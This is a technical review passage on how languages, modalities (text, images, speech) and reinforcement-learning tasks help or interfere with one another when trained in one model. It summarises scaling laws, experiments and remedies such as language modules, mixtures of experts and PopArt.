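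The two large studies disagree about why some languages help more than others. Longpre and colleagues found that a shared script had the strongest effect, and suggest that related languages help mainly through the words and word pieces they share. In the small models of Chang and colleagues, similarity of grammar accounted for 24.2% of the variation in performance, and adding shared vocabulary and geographical closeness raised that only to 26.4%. Part of the disagreement may arise because Longpre and colleagues used one multilingual vocabulary, whereas Chang and colleagues built a separate one for each target language.

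The score compares the two models at equal amounts of target-language text. At equal total training, the bilingual model would perform better only if the score were above 1, and both averages are far below that.

The scores also depend on model size. For pairs that interfered in small models, such as English as a source for Chinese, the score moved towards zero as the models grew. Pairs that already helped each other gained slightly more. Training for longer made little difference to which pairs helped each other and which interfered.

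### A scaling law for the number of languages

To predict the effect of adding many languages, Longpre and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models trained on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text from each. The loss on any one language is

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D_t^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D_t is the amount of training text in the target language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The middle term is the part of the loss due to limited model size, and the last term is the part due to limited text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

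The exponent φ was positive (0.11), so the model-size term grows as languages are added, which is the curse of multilinguality. The exponent ψ was negative (−0.04), so the text term shrinks and each language needs less text of its own when trained alongside others, which is positive transfer.

If a developer quadruples the number of languages but keeps the model size and the text per language the same, the model-size term rises by about 16% (4^0.11 ≈ 1.16) and the text term falls by about 5%. The total loss therefore falls only if the text term is at least three times as large as the model-size term. This fits the pattern in the smaller models of Chang and colleagues. Adding languages helps a language with 1 million tokens, which is mostly limited by its text, but hurts a language with 1 billion tokens in a tiny model, which is mostly limited by the model's size.

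The law also gives the way to add languages with the least compute and no loss in quality, provided that the original model already made the best use of its compute. Each term has to return to its old value, so r times as many languages require multiplying the model size by r^(φ/α) and the text per language by r^(ψ/β). With four times as many languages, the model has to be 1.4 times as large. Each language needs 32% less text, but the total across all languages is 2.74 times as large. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times total text, so it rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.84.

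The alternative is to train four models, each as large as the original and covering a quarter of the languages. The table shows both options for an invented model of 10 languages.

| | Original: 10 languages | One model of 40 languages | Four models of 10 languages each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters to store | 2 billion | 2.8 billion | 8 billion |
| Total training tokens | 100 billion | 274 billion | 400 billion |
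| Tokens per language | 10 billion | 6.85 billion | 10 billion |
| Training compute | 1 | 3.84 | 4 |
| Parameters used per token of output | 2 billion | 2.8 billion | 2 billion |

The shared model takes only 4% less compute to train than the separate models, and a small error in either exponent could erase that difference. Its clearer advantage is that it has 2.8 billion parameters, while the separate models have 8 billion in total. But each separate model takes less compute to run, because a request in one language uses only 2 billion parameters.

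Saving text may matter more than saving compute. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. Separate models trained on 10 billion tokens per language would have to repeat the Hindi and Swahili text, with diminishing returns. The law doesn't account for repetition, so it probably understates the value of sharing for such languages.

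In *ATLAS*, a summary on Google's research site, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) report that adding languages makes a model slightly worse at each one because the languages share its limited capacity. To double the number of languages without this loss, they estimate that the model must be 1.18 times as large and train on 1.66 times as much text. Their largest training mixture had 50 languages, so applying this rule to several hundred is an extrapolation.

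In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, He, Benhaim and colleagues (2025) used more than 100 models and 23 languages to argue that the loss on a language family depends on that family's share of the training text, regardless of which other families are included. Longpre and colleagues tested this earlier law and their own on mixtures held out of the fitting. The earlier law explained 70% of the variation in loss, while theirs, which includes a separate effect for the languages that most often accompany the target language, explained 82%. He and colleagues' assumption is therefore a fair approximation, but the other languages in the mixture do affect the loss.

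### Is the cause too many languages or poor data?

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether the curse of multilinguality appears at all in larger models. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. In every model, 40 billion of these tokens were English, and the rest came from 25 to 400 languages.

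They divided the remaining text among the languages in two ways. Natural sampling gives each language a share proportional to its amount of text. Temperature sampling, a common alternative, gives rare languages a larger share by first raising each language's amount of text to a power below 1. At their temperature of 3.3, the power is 1/3.3, or about 0.3. If one language has 1,000 times as much text as another, the rarer language gets about 0.1% of their combined examples under natural sampling and about 11% under temperature sampling.

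| Languages besides English | English loss, natural sampling | English loss, temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

Under natural sampling, the model's loss on English was the same with 400 languages as with 25. Under temperature sampling, it rose steadily by a total of 0.032, which is about a 3% increase in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. English benchmark scores fell by about half a point under natural sampling and one point under temperature sampling, both within the margin of error.

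The other languages followed the same pattern. Their average loss stayed stable under natural sampling and rose by up to about 0.1 under temperature sampling. Part of that rise came from training on less text in the existing languages, because the total number of tokens was fixed and adding languages left fewer for each existing one. The rise was smaller when Foroutan and colleagues kept the amount of text for the existing languages constant at each step.

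They conclude that the number of languages is not the main problem. In their view, temperature sampling does harm because it fills training with noisy text from very rare languages, which they call a "curse of data quality". It also reduces the amount of German and French text, which they think helps with English. These explanations are plausible, but the rarest languages also tend to have the worst text, so the runs can't separate the effect of rarity from that of quality.

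Changing the order of languages in training did not help. Foroutan and colleagues tried starting with English alone, or with English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian, before adding the rest. The model temporarily got worse at its earlier languages whenever new ones were added. The languages added last ended with about the same loss regardless of order. English did better when it came first, but mainly because those runs contained more English.

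*ÜberWeb* (2026), from DatologyAI, goes further and attributes the curse to correctable faults in the training data. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The team trained 3-billion-parameter models on equal parts English and one of 13 other languages. Improving only the English text, through filtering, selection and rewriting, raised scores in 12 of the 13 languages, by 3.9% on average. Improving the text in both languages raised them by 16.9%. Better text in the other language also raised English scores by 1.2%.

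These experiments are good evidence that data quality affects transfer, since better English text improved performance in languages whose own text had not changed. They are much weaker evidence about the curse of multilinguality, because each model was trained on exactly two languages and the experiments don't test how adding a third or a thirtieth would affect performance. A model can improve at every language through cleaner data and still be worse at each than an equally large model trained on equally clean text in that language alone.

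### Reconciling the results

Model size explains some of the disagreement. Foroutan and colleagues also ran an experiment much like Chang and colleagues', but with a model of 1.1 billion parameters. They added as many as 135 billion tokens of English to a fixed 90 billion tokens of non-English text. The loss on the other languages hardly changed, whereas additions on a similar relative scale had badly hurt models of 45 million parameters. The contrast is probably less extreme than it looks, because once a model has plenty of text, a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in the amount of text. The same result therefore looks worse when reported as losing "63% of the data" than when reported as a change in loss.

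Sampling explains why 400 languages could be harmless in one study even though the scaling law predicts worse performance. If the law held that far, going from 25 to 400 equally represented languages would raise the model-size term by about 36%. But under natural sampling, the extra languages were far from equally represented. *ÜberWeb* counts 699 million Russian documents and 15 million Bengali documents in FineWeb2, the web collection that Foroutan and colleagues used. Hundreds of other languages in FineWeb2 have far less text than Bengali, so the last few hundred languages added little to what the model had to learn.

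Competition for capacity would also leave the loss on English stable. In the simplified network of Huang and colleagues, common tasks take up capacity first and rare tasks get what is left. English makes up 40% of the text, so it should be the last language to get worse. A stable loss on English is therefore reassuring for English speakers, but it is weak evidence that the model has enough capacity for its rarest languages.

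The studies also start from different baselines. Chang and colleagues compared one language with eleven, while Foroutan and colleagues started from 25 languages besides English, so their flat line leaves out any harm from adding the first 25. Longpre and colleagues compared each multilingual model with a single-language model of the same size, trained on the same total amount of text, so each language in a 50-language model had only a fiftieth of the text its baseline had. Loss rose with every increase in the number of languages, but much of that rise must come from having less text per language. Their law is more informative than the raw comparison because it separates the effect of adding languages from the effect of reducing the text for each one.

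The dispute also overstates the opposition between data quality and capacity. If noisy text takes up parameters without teaching the model anything useful, cleaning the text frees capacity. A shortage of good text in a rare language can limit the model long before its size does.

On this evidence, covering many languages is only a modest burden for a large model, and the curse of multilinguality gives little reason to expect one multilingual model to be much worse than separate models. But a model meant for a single well-documented language may not need the others. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, multilingual training required more compute to reach the same loss, and the penalty was largest for English. Given a long enough training run, a single-language model trained from scratch also overtook one that started from a multilingual model.

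### Separate parameters for each language

If languages compete for parameters, one remedy is to give each language some of its own. Pfeiffer and colleagues built a model called X-MOD with about 270 million shared parameters and 7 million more for each language. Each language's own parameters are in modules, which are small extra layers placed throughout the network. A French sentence passes through only the shared layers and the French modules, so adding a language makes the model larger but not slower.

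When Pfeiffer and colleagues increased the number of languages from 13 to 60, the fully shared model got worse, while X-MOD held steady or improved slightly. With 60 languages, X-MOD averaged 73.5% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, against 72.5% for the shared model, and scored 62.8 against 58.8 at finding names in text. The models were matched on compute but not on total size, since X-MOD's 60 modules bring it to about 690 million parameters. With only 13 languages and a short training run, the shared model was slightly ahead.

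The modules had to be included from the start of training. When Pfeiffer and colleagues trained a fully shared model first and added modules for each language afterwards, it performed much like the shared model, including the decline as more languages were added. Once X-MOD was trained, however, they could add a new language without making it worse at the others, by freezing the shared layers and training only a new module and vocabulary. On the sentence task, X-MOD did as well on languages added this way as on those included from the start.

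In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024) made several copies of XGLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 30 languages. They then continued training each copy, or expert, separately on a different group drawn from 16 of those languages. For comparison, they trained one more copy on all 16 languages, with as much text as all the experts together.

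The best arrangement was eight experts with two similar languages each. After 21 billion tokens of further training, their average perplexity was 11.77, against 12.68 for the single model (lower is better). Every language improved, but unevenly. Hindi went from 13.68 to 10.52, and English only from 12.69 to 12.55. Running one expert at a time takes no more compute than running the single model, but storing all eight takes eight times as many parameters.

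Separating the languages completely worked less well than pairing them. In a shorter run of 10.5 billion tokens, 16 experts with one language each did worse than the eight two-language experts in every language except Swahili, which the grouping had paired with Vietnamese, a distant language. Since the total amount of training was fixed, the two-language experts also trained for twice as many steps as the one-language experts, which may explain some of their advantage. Every expert, even those with a single language, began as a copy of a model that had already learned 30 languages.

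## Do text, images and speech help or hurt one another in one model?

Text, images and speech are a harder test of sharing within one model than languages are, because they have less in common. A French sentence and an English one can describe the same scene with similar grammar and many of the same letters, while a photograph enters the model as a grid of numbers or codes rather than words. Models also learn these types of data at different speeds. Even so, recent models trained on text and images together lose little or nothing on text and usually improve on visual tasks. Fewer studies cover speech, and their results are more mixed.

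### The competition barrier

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, gave the first broad quantitative account of how types of data interact. They ran more than 250 experiments on seven types, or modalities: text, code, images, speech, molecules written as strings of symbols, images with captions, and speech with transcripts. They converted all the data into tokens, 1,024 for each image, so that a single model could learn to predict it.

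They first trained models on one type of data each, with 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters. According to their fitted scaling laws, doubling a model's size removes about 9% of the loss due to limited size for images, 12% for text, 19% for speech and 23% for code. In joint training, models improved on different types of data at different times. In one run on speech and text, a 2.7-billion-parameter model made no progress on speech for about 15,000 steps. Such pauses were less common in larger models.

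For a model trained on equal amounts of two types, i and j, they fitted the law

L_joint = (L_i + L_j)/2 − C + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L_i and L_j are the losses of two separate models of the same size, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. C is the most that the two types can help each other. The last two terms represent competition, which fades as the model and its data grow. The joint model beats the separate ones on average when

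C > A/N^α + B/D^β.

Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where C equals the sum of the competition terms the competition barrier. For example, if C were 0.10 and the competition terms added up to 0.15, sharing would raise the average loss by 0.05. If a larger model cut those terms to 0.06, sharing would lower it by 0.04.

For speech and text, the law predicted that crossing the barrier would take the least compute with 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. The researchers then trained models with 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and the joint model did better than the average of the separate speech and text models. This was an impressive prediction, since they had fitted the law to models less than a quarter of that size. But they ran only one such test, on one pair of modalities, and the other predicted crossings remained extrapolations. The law also averages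 the two losses, so a model can cross the barrier while getting worse at text if it improves more on speech.

*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) points out that a barrier follows from treating C as a constant. The competition terms shrink towards zero while C stays fixed, so any pair of modalities with a positive C must eventually benefit. The experiments could therefore show when competition ends, but they could not test whether it ends, because that is built into the formula.

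To find where the benefit comes from, Ma and Narayanan varied how many training examples contained both types of data. In one task, a small network received pictures and recordings of digits and had to output four digits. Three could be determined from the pictures or the recordings alone, but the fourth was the last digit of the sum of a pictured digit and a spoken one. Extra unpaired pictures and recordings helped with the first three but never with the sum. Paired examples helped with the sum only after the network had trained on about 2,900 different ones, or about 40,000 counting repeats. These were small classification tasks, so the thresholds won't carry over to large models. But the results suggest that no amount of unrelated text and images can teach everything that captioned images can.

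### What images cost in text performance

Many models that accept images started as fully trained language models. A native multimodal model instead learns from several types of data from the start, which makes it easier to compare with a text-only model. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained mixture-of-experts models on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. The table gives the average score on 16 text benchmarks for the largest model, which uses 3 billion parameters per token. The last column is an estimate from the paper's scaling law.

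| Multimodal tokens added | Average text score | Extra total compute needed to match text-only loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.77 | none |
| 25 billion | 45.50 | 4.7% |
| 50 billion | 45.21 | 9.8% |
| 75 billion | 46.03 | 16.9% |

When the amount of text was held equal, adding images did no harm and may have helped slightly. When total compute was held equal, images hurt performance, because the compute spent on them could have gone to more text. A developer who wants only a text model would therefore do better without images. But the estimated penalty was smaller than the extra compute the images required (10%, 20% or 30%) in every case, so the images partly offset the loss from training on less text.

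Gains of about a point are weak evidence, since scores on individual tests varied a lot during training. Wu and colleagues emphasize spatial reasoning most, where models trained with images did better on written questions about mazes and maps, by a margin that grew with model size. This is plausibly positive transfer, but the text-only model's score on the spatial benchmark dropped from 40.28 to 35.95 between its last two checkpoints, so the size of the gap at any one checkpoint is unreliable.

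In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models that generate images as well as interpret them. At the largest compute budget they compared, the joint model's perplexity on web text was 13.3, against 13.6 for a text-only model (lower is better). When both were mixtures of experts, the text-only model did better, at 12.0 against 12.3. Both differences are only about 2%.

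They attribute much of the harm to captions rather than to images. Adding 520 billion tokens of video without words to 520 billion tokens of text did not worsen perplexity on web text. Adding captioned images instead gave the worst perplexity of any mixture they tried. Captions don't read like ordinary web pages, and the caption collections that differed more from web text did more damage, though they tested only three. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) also found captions unusual. It added images to existing language models and measured almost no transfer to captioned images, while documents that mix text and pictures behaved more like ordinary text.

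Captions can't be the whole explanation. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and Oxford, paired 50 billion tokens of text with 50 billion tokens of visual data. Natural images, mostly without captions, raised text perplexity by 0.075, while plain-coloured backgrounds lowered it by 0.211. The researchers conclude that complex images compete with text for capacity, while simple ones leave room for a benefit. Competition for capacity is a reasonable explanation of the harm, but the benefit is harder to explain because a plain red square contains no knowledge that could help with language. The benefit probably comes from some side effect on training, which makes it a poor guide to what models can learn from real images.

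### Text helps images more than images help text

The same project held visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Scores rose on every group of visual question-answering tests, including those on charts and general knowledge, and the model also generated better images. Training on image captioning, however, made language performance slightly worse, and training on image generation made little difference to it.

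Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of the same kind plus 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images. All the mixed models did better on visual questions, despite having a fifth as much training on that task. Developers who only want a model to answer questions about images therefore still have good reason to train it on text, though there is much less reason to add images when training a model only for text.

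### Which parameters should the types share?

In a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compared several ways of sharing these parts between text and images, using the easiest pairings: ordinary text with plain backgrounds, and natural images with very simple artificial text. The table shows the change from separate models, and negative numbers are improvements.

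| Parts kept separate for text and images | Text perplexity | Image loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward layers and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Feed-forward layers, attention and final normalisation | about 0 | about 0 |

Full sharing hurt both types, and full separation removed both the harm and the benefit. Separating only the feed-forward layers worked best. That version also had 2.3 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, although each token still used only 1.5 billion. This supports the view that much of the conflict comes from a shortage of capacity, which developers can relieve without slowing the model.

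A mixture of experts can learn such a division by itself. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models that take images and text as input but produce only text. Mixtures of experts clearly outperformed conventional models with the same number of active parameters. The gap narrowed as the models grew, as we would expect if small models benefit most from extra capacity. Models that learned where to send each token also did better than models with a fixed rule that sent images to one set of parameters and text to another. The study compared multimodal designs only with one another, so its results don't measure how much adding images hurts text performance.

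In both projects that examined the experts, they came to specialise by type of data without being instructed to. Shukor and colleagues found the sharpest division in the first and last layers, with more sharing in between. In the models of Tong and colleagues, most experts handled text, especially in the early layers, and experts for images or for both types became more common in later layers. The same experts tended to handle both image interpretation and generation, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer.

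This division reduces the conflict but doesn't clearly eliminate it. Tong and colleagues' best mixture of experts had much lower text perplexity than a conventional joint model, but it also had many more parameters in total, which would help even if there were no conflict. It was still slightly behind a text-only mixture of experts, which is a better comparison.

Making models larger may create a different problem, because their need for visual data grows faster than their need for text. Tong and colleagues estimate that, in conventional models, the best ratio of visual data to text is 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion. A large joint model would then have either too few images or more text than it can use efficiently. Using mixtures of experts roughly halved the difference between the two growth rates.

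### Adding speech

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) measured text, images and audio together in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, using 268 runs of mixture-of-experts models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. Text and images interfered with each other. Images strongly harmed audio, while audio had a negligible effect on text and images. Averaging over two types, as the 2023 law does, would hide this asymmetry.

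Their own law gives each type its own loss and treats sharing as a reduction in the model's effective size:

N_eff = N · e^(c(1 − h)),

where h is that type's share of the training tokens and c is a fitted constant, negative when the other types take up capacity. A similar factor adjusts the effective amount of data. If c were −0.5 and the type made up half the training data, the factor would be e^(−0.25), or about 0.78. The model would perform on that type like a model with 78% of its parameters.

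The resulting penalty in loss vanishes as models grow, as Khandelwal and colleagues note, but only because each extra parameter matters less in a large model. The 78% is the same at every size, so a specialist could always match the generalist with 22% fewer parameters. The law also has no equivalent of C, so a type that loses both effective parameters and effective data never starts to benefit from sharing. These features come from the chosen formula and are not separate findings. The formula predicted eight of nine losses in new runs to within 2.6%, which is good for planning a training run but may be too coarse to determine how a small penalty changes with scale.

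Results from individual speech models are mixed. *OpusLM* (2025) reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained jointly on speech and text, scored 46.2 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. SmolLM2, a text model of the same size, scored 51.7. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) reports that a language model with 3 billion parameters got better at text after training on 1.67 trillion tokens of speech and text. The paper calls this positive transfer, but it compares the model with its own starting point, so some of the gain may come from more training on text. A model given the same extra text without speech would have been a better baseline.

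The proportion of text matters most when developers add new types of data to a finished language model. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' runs, further training with only 20% text caused text loss to rise sharply without settling, whereas loss in a run with 80% text stayed close to the law's prediction. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) treats preserving language ability as a primary constraint when adding other types of data to an open model, and cites an earlier project that kept at least 70% text for the same reason.

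### Interference within a conversation

Some researchers also use "task interference" for an effect that involves no training. A model answers a question worse because the earlier part of the conversation was about a different task. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, measured this in four models on three text tasks and three image tasks. They placed one, three or five solved examples before each question and calculated

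switch cost = 100 × (score after another task − score after the same task) / (score after the same task).

Moving from text examples to an image question lowered scores by 13% to 43% on average, depending on the model and the number of examples. Moving from image examples to a text question lowered them by at most about 8%. In the worst case, GPT-4.1-mini scored 62.6% lower on image questions after three mathematics questions than after three other image questions. The reverse switch lowered its score by 4.8%.

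These drops overstate the harm from distracting examples, because in the baseline the model saw solved examples of the same task. Those examples show the model what kind of answer to give, so part of each drop comes from losing them. Kawarada and colleagues chose this baseline so that every question would follow a conversation with the same number of examples. Not having same-task examples may also contribute to the asymmetry, because the image tasks called for very short answers or captions close to human ones, and a model could lose many points just by answering in the wrong style. The model's weights don't change, so a user can avoid the effect by starting a new conversation.

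## Does reinforcement learning on many tasks at once work?

Reinforcement learning on many tasks at once now works well when the tasks have a lot in common, such as walking, running and climbing stairs with one simulated robot. In recent experiments on such tasks, an agent that learned them together did better than agents that each learned one. On video games that have little in common, a shared agent can match the average score of separate agents, but it still does worse on many individual games. Joint training used to make agents worse so often that researchers trained a separate agent for each task or added mechanisms to keep the tasks apart.

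### Why interference was worst here

The earlier experiments used datasets of text and images collected in advance, but a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by repeatedly observing the state of its environment, choosing an action and receiving a reward. Its policy is its way of choosing actions. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much future reward an action will lead to. The policy network is called the actor, and the value network is called the critic.

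Rewards can differ greatly in scale between tasks. Suppose a success is worth 1 point in one game and 1,000 in another, and the critic's estimates are 10% too low in both. With the usual squared-error loss, the gradient is proportional to the error, so the second game's gradient on the shared parameters is 1,000 times as large. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, trained one agent on nine tasks for a simulated humanoid and found that losses and gradient sizes varied widely between tasks under this loss. Developers can't simply correct for the scale beforehand, because the rewards an agent collects grow as it improves.

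The critic also learns partly from its own predictions. Its training target for an action is

y = r + γ·V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the critic's current estimate for the next state, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If r is 1, γ is 0.99 and the next state's estimate is 50, the target is 50.5. Now suppose an update for another task accidentally raises that estimate to 80. The target jumps to 80.2, although nothing about the task has changed, and the critic can pass the error back to earlier states. In supervised learning, interference can spoil a model's answers but leaves the correct ones alone.

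Finally, an agent that gets worse at a task also collects worse data about it. A robot that has forgotten how to stand, for example, collects fewer examples of standing to learn from, whereas a language model that briefly gets worse at French still receives good French text in the next batch.

### Ray interference

In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analysed how an agent's dependence on data it generates itself combines with shared parameters. They found that learning can pass through a series of plateaus, with the agent learning one thing at a time even when learning everything in parallel would be faster. They connected the plateaus to saddle points, flat regions where training slows although further improvement is possible.

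A task that an agent already does fairly well can influence learning more than one it almost always fails. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and gets a reward of 1 for the correct one. It chooses correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a parameter. Its expected reward is p, and the gradient of that reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p). The gradient is 0.25 for a task the agent gets right half the time, but about 0.01, or 25 times smaller, for a task it gets right 1% of the time.

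Supervised training makes larger updates on the harder task, whereas reinforcement learning makes smaller ones because it so rarely receives a reward there. A supervised learner is shown the correct answer and minimises −log p, where p is the probability it gives that answer. Its gradient has length 1 − p, which is 0.5 for the easier task and 0.99 for the harder one. In reinforcement learning, if the tasks share parameters, updates for the easier task can make success on the harder one even rarer. Progress on the harder task may have to wait until p is close to 1 on the easier task and that task's gradient fades.

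### Older remedies

One early solution was to train a separate expert on each task and then combine them. In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained an expert on each of several Atari games, then trained one student network to imitate them all. They converted each expert's value estimates into probabilities of choosing each action, which put every game on the same scale. The experts had already finished learning, so the student's targets stayed fixed. The drawback is that every task needs a trained expert before the student can start learning.

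*Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) trains the specialists and a shared policy at the same time. Each task has its own policy, which is trained to maximize the task's reward minus a penalty for departing from the shared policy. The shared policy is trained to imitate the task policies. Useful behavior learned on one task can therefore spread to the others, but each task's policy can still depart from the shared policy where the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

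Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, dealt with reward scales directly. Their agent tracks the mean μ and spread σ of the value targets in each game. The critic outputs a normalised number n, which stands for a value of σn + μ. Whenever μ or σ changes, the algorithm adjusts the critic's last layer to keep the values it represents the same. For example, if μ is 0 and σ rises from 10 to 100, an output of 0.5 becomes 0.05, and the value is still 5. Without this correction, each change of scale would disrupt what the critic had learned. A single agent trained this way on 57 Atari games had a median score above human level.

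Other researchers tried to remove conflicts between gradients, as PCGrad does. Kurin and colleagues found that, in reinforcement learning too, plain, well-regularized training does about as well. They suggested that many of these methods may work partly as regularizers. If so, some of the reported gains did not come from resolving conflicts between tasks.

### Plain networks, made larger

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) asked whether specialised network designs were any better supported by evidence than the gradient methods. They used Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or pressing a button. For these tasks, several research groups had built networks that route each task through different modules, or mix a separate set of parameters for each. These networks often had more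 parameters than the simple networks they were compared with, so their advantage could have come from size.

McLean and colleagues widened a plain network with three hidden layers until it had about as many parameters as each of three specialised designs. It matched or beat all of them, both on a 10-task version of Meta-World and on the full 50 tasks. Widening it further improved it more, with diminishing returns. They left out some training techniques that two of the specialised methods had originally used, so the test compares the networks rather than the complete methods.

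The extra size mattered much more for the critic than for the actor. When McLean and colleagues shrank the actor's layers from 1,024 units to 400 or even 200, performance changed little, but shrinking the critic's layers from the same width caused a large drop. They attribute this to the critic's harder job of estimating values for every action in every task.

McLean and colleagues also examined plasticity, the ability of a network to keep learning. A high share of dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input, is a common sign that a network is losing this ability. With 10 tasks, larger networks had more dormant neurons, but with 50 tasks there were almost none at any size. They conclude that training on a variety of tasks keeps a large network's neurons active. Even with more dormant neurons, the larger networks had higher success rates on 10 tasks. The dormant neurons would be a problem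 when an agent had to learn something new, which these experiments did not test.

### A shared agent that beats specialists

McLean and colleagues compared shared agents only with other shared agents, but Nauman and colleagues also compared theirs with specialists. Their experiments covered 283 tasks, including Meta-World, simulated dogs and humanoids, a robot hand that manipulates dozens of objects, and Atari games. Their method, BRC, combines three design choices.

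BRC uses a very large critic, with up to a billion parameters in some experiments. The critic normalises the values passed between its layers and has shortcut connections that skip layers. These features are essential, since performance fell when Nauman and colleagues enlarged an ordinary critic.

The BRC critic assigns probabilities to 101 possible values between −10 and 10 instead of predicting a single value. The method divides each task's rewards by the largest return seen so far on that task, so that all tasks fit this range. It then trains the critic with cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models to predict the next token. The gradient for each of the 101 outputs is the difference between two probabilities, so its size is at most 1 however wrong the estimate is, while the gradient of squared error has no such limit.

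The agent also receives a task embedding, a list of 32 numbers that identifies the task, which it adjusts during training. On a mixed set of robots, tasks for similar bodies ended up with similar embeddings. Giving each task its own output layer, the main alternative, did worse at every size tested.

Nauman and colleagues tried every combination of the three choices on nine humanoid tasks and attributed 62% of the improvement to the larger critic. Gradients also conflicted less often as the critic grew, as Huang and colleagues found in language models. But the same happened in single-task agents, so reduced competition between tasks does not fully explain the decline.

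Joint training helped most clearly on 20 difficult tasks for a humanoid with hands, including crossing hurdles, balancing and placing objects on a bookshelf. The shared agent matched the performance of the best single-task methods with half as much experience per task. It also needed only one fortieth as many parameter updates in total, because each update served all 20 tasks and training took half as long. The saving in computation was smaller because Nauman and colleagues used batches four times the usual size.

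Nauman and colleagues also found that training on more tasks improved performance on a fixed set of tasks. They trained agents on three, six or nine humanoid tasks and compared them on the three tasks they all shared. The gains were clearest in the largest networks. In their experiments, single-task agents stopped benefiting from larger networks at about 64 million parameters, while multi-task agents were still improving beyond 250 million.

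These comparisons give every agent the same amount of experience on each task it learns, so the agent that learned 20 tasks had 20 times as much total experience as any one specialist. The experiments did not include a specialist trained on its one task for that larger total.

### Performance falls from 10 tasks to 160

Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*. They trained Decision Transformers on 10 to 160 simulated control tasks. A Decision Transformer is a network that learns from recorded behaviour by predicting the next action, much as a language model predicts the next token. The table gives the models' average normalised scores, including those of two versions that divide the tasks among parts of the network.

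| Model | 10 tasks | 80 tasks | 160 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared network, 1.5 million parameters | 82.4 | 65.1 | 61.5 |
| Shared network, 173 million parameters | 88.2 | 75.7 | 71.7 |
| Experts for random groups of tasks | 89.1 | 78.9 | 76.7 |
| Experts for groups with similar gradients | 89.2 | 80.7 | 78.2 |

Enlarging the shared network helped up to about 20 million parameters, but enlarging it further made no meaningful difference. Most of the decline in scores came in the first 40 tasks, and scores fell only slowly beyond 80.

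Kong and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to growing gradient conflict, because the average similarity between each task's gradient and the combined gradient fell along with the scores. But this similarity would fall as tasks were added even if none of them conflicted. If N tasks have perpendicular gradients of equal length, each one's cosine similarity with their sum is 1/√N, which is 0.32 for 10 tasks and 0.08 for 160. It would also fall steeply at first and then level off, as the measured similarity did. The scores did drop, but the gradient measurements are weak evidence that conflict was the cause.

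Their remedy is to train the network in three stages. First, they train a shared network on all the tasks until gradient conflict peaks. Next, they freeze the shared network, divide the tasks into groups and add an expert for each group, which trains only on that group. Finally, they freeze the experts too and train a router that sets each expert's weight. With 40 experts for 160 tasks, each expert learns roughly four tasks. Unlike most mixtures of experts, this one runs every expert on every input, so each added expert makes the agent slower. Using only the four highest-weighted experts made performance worse.

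When Kong and colleagues added experts but trained the whole network at once on 160 tasks, it scored 71.9, about the same as a shared network of similar size. The score improved when they split the tasks into groups, each with its own expert, because updates for one group could no longer disturb another group's expert. Even random groups provided most of the gain, so reducing the number of tasks per expert mattered more than choosing which tasks to group together. As in Khan's emotion experiment, the problem seems to come more from the training process than from a shortage of parameters.

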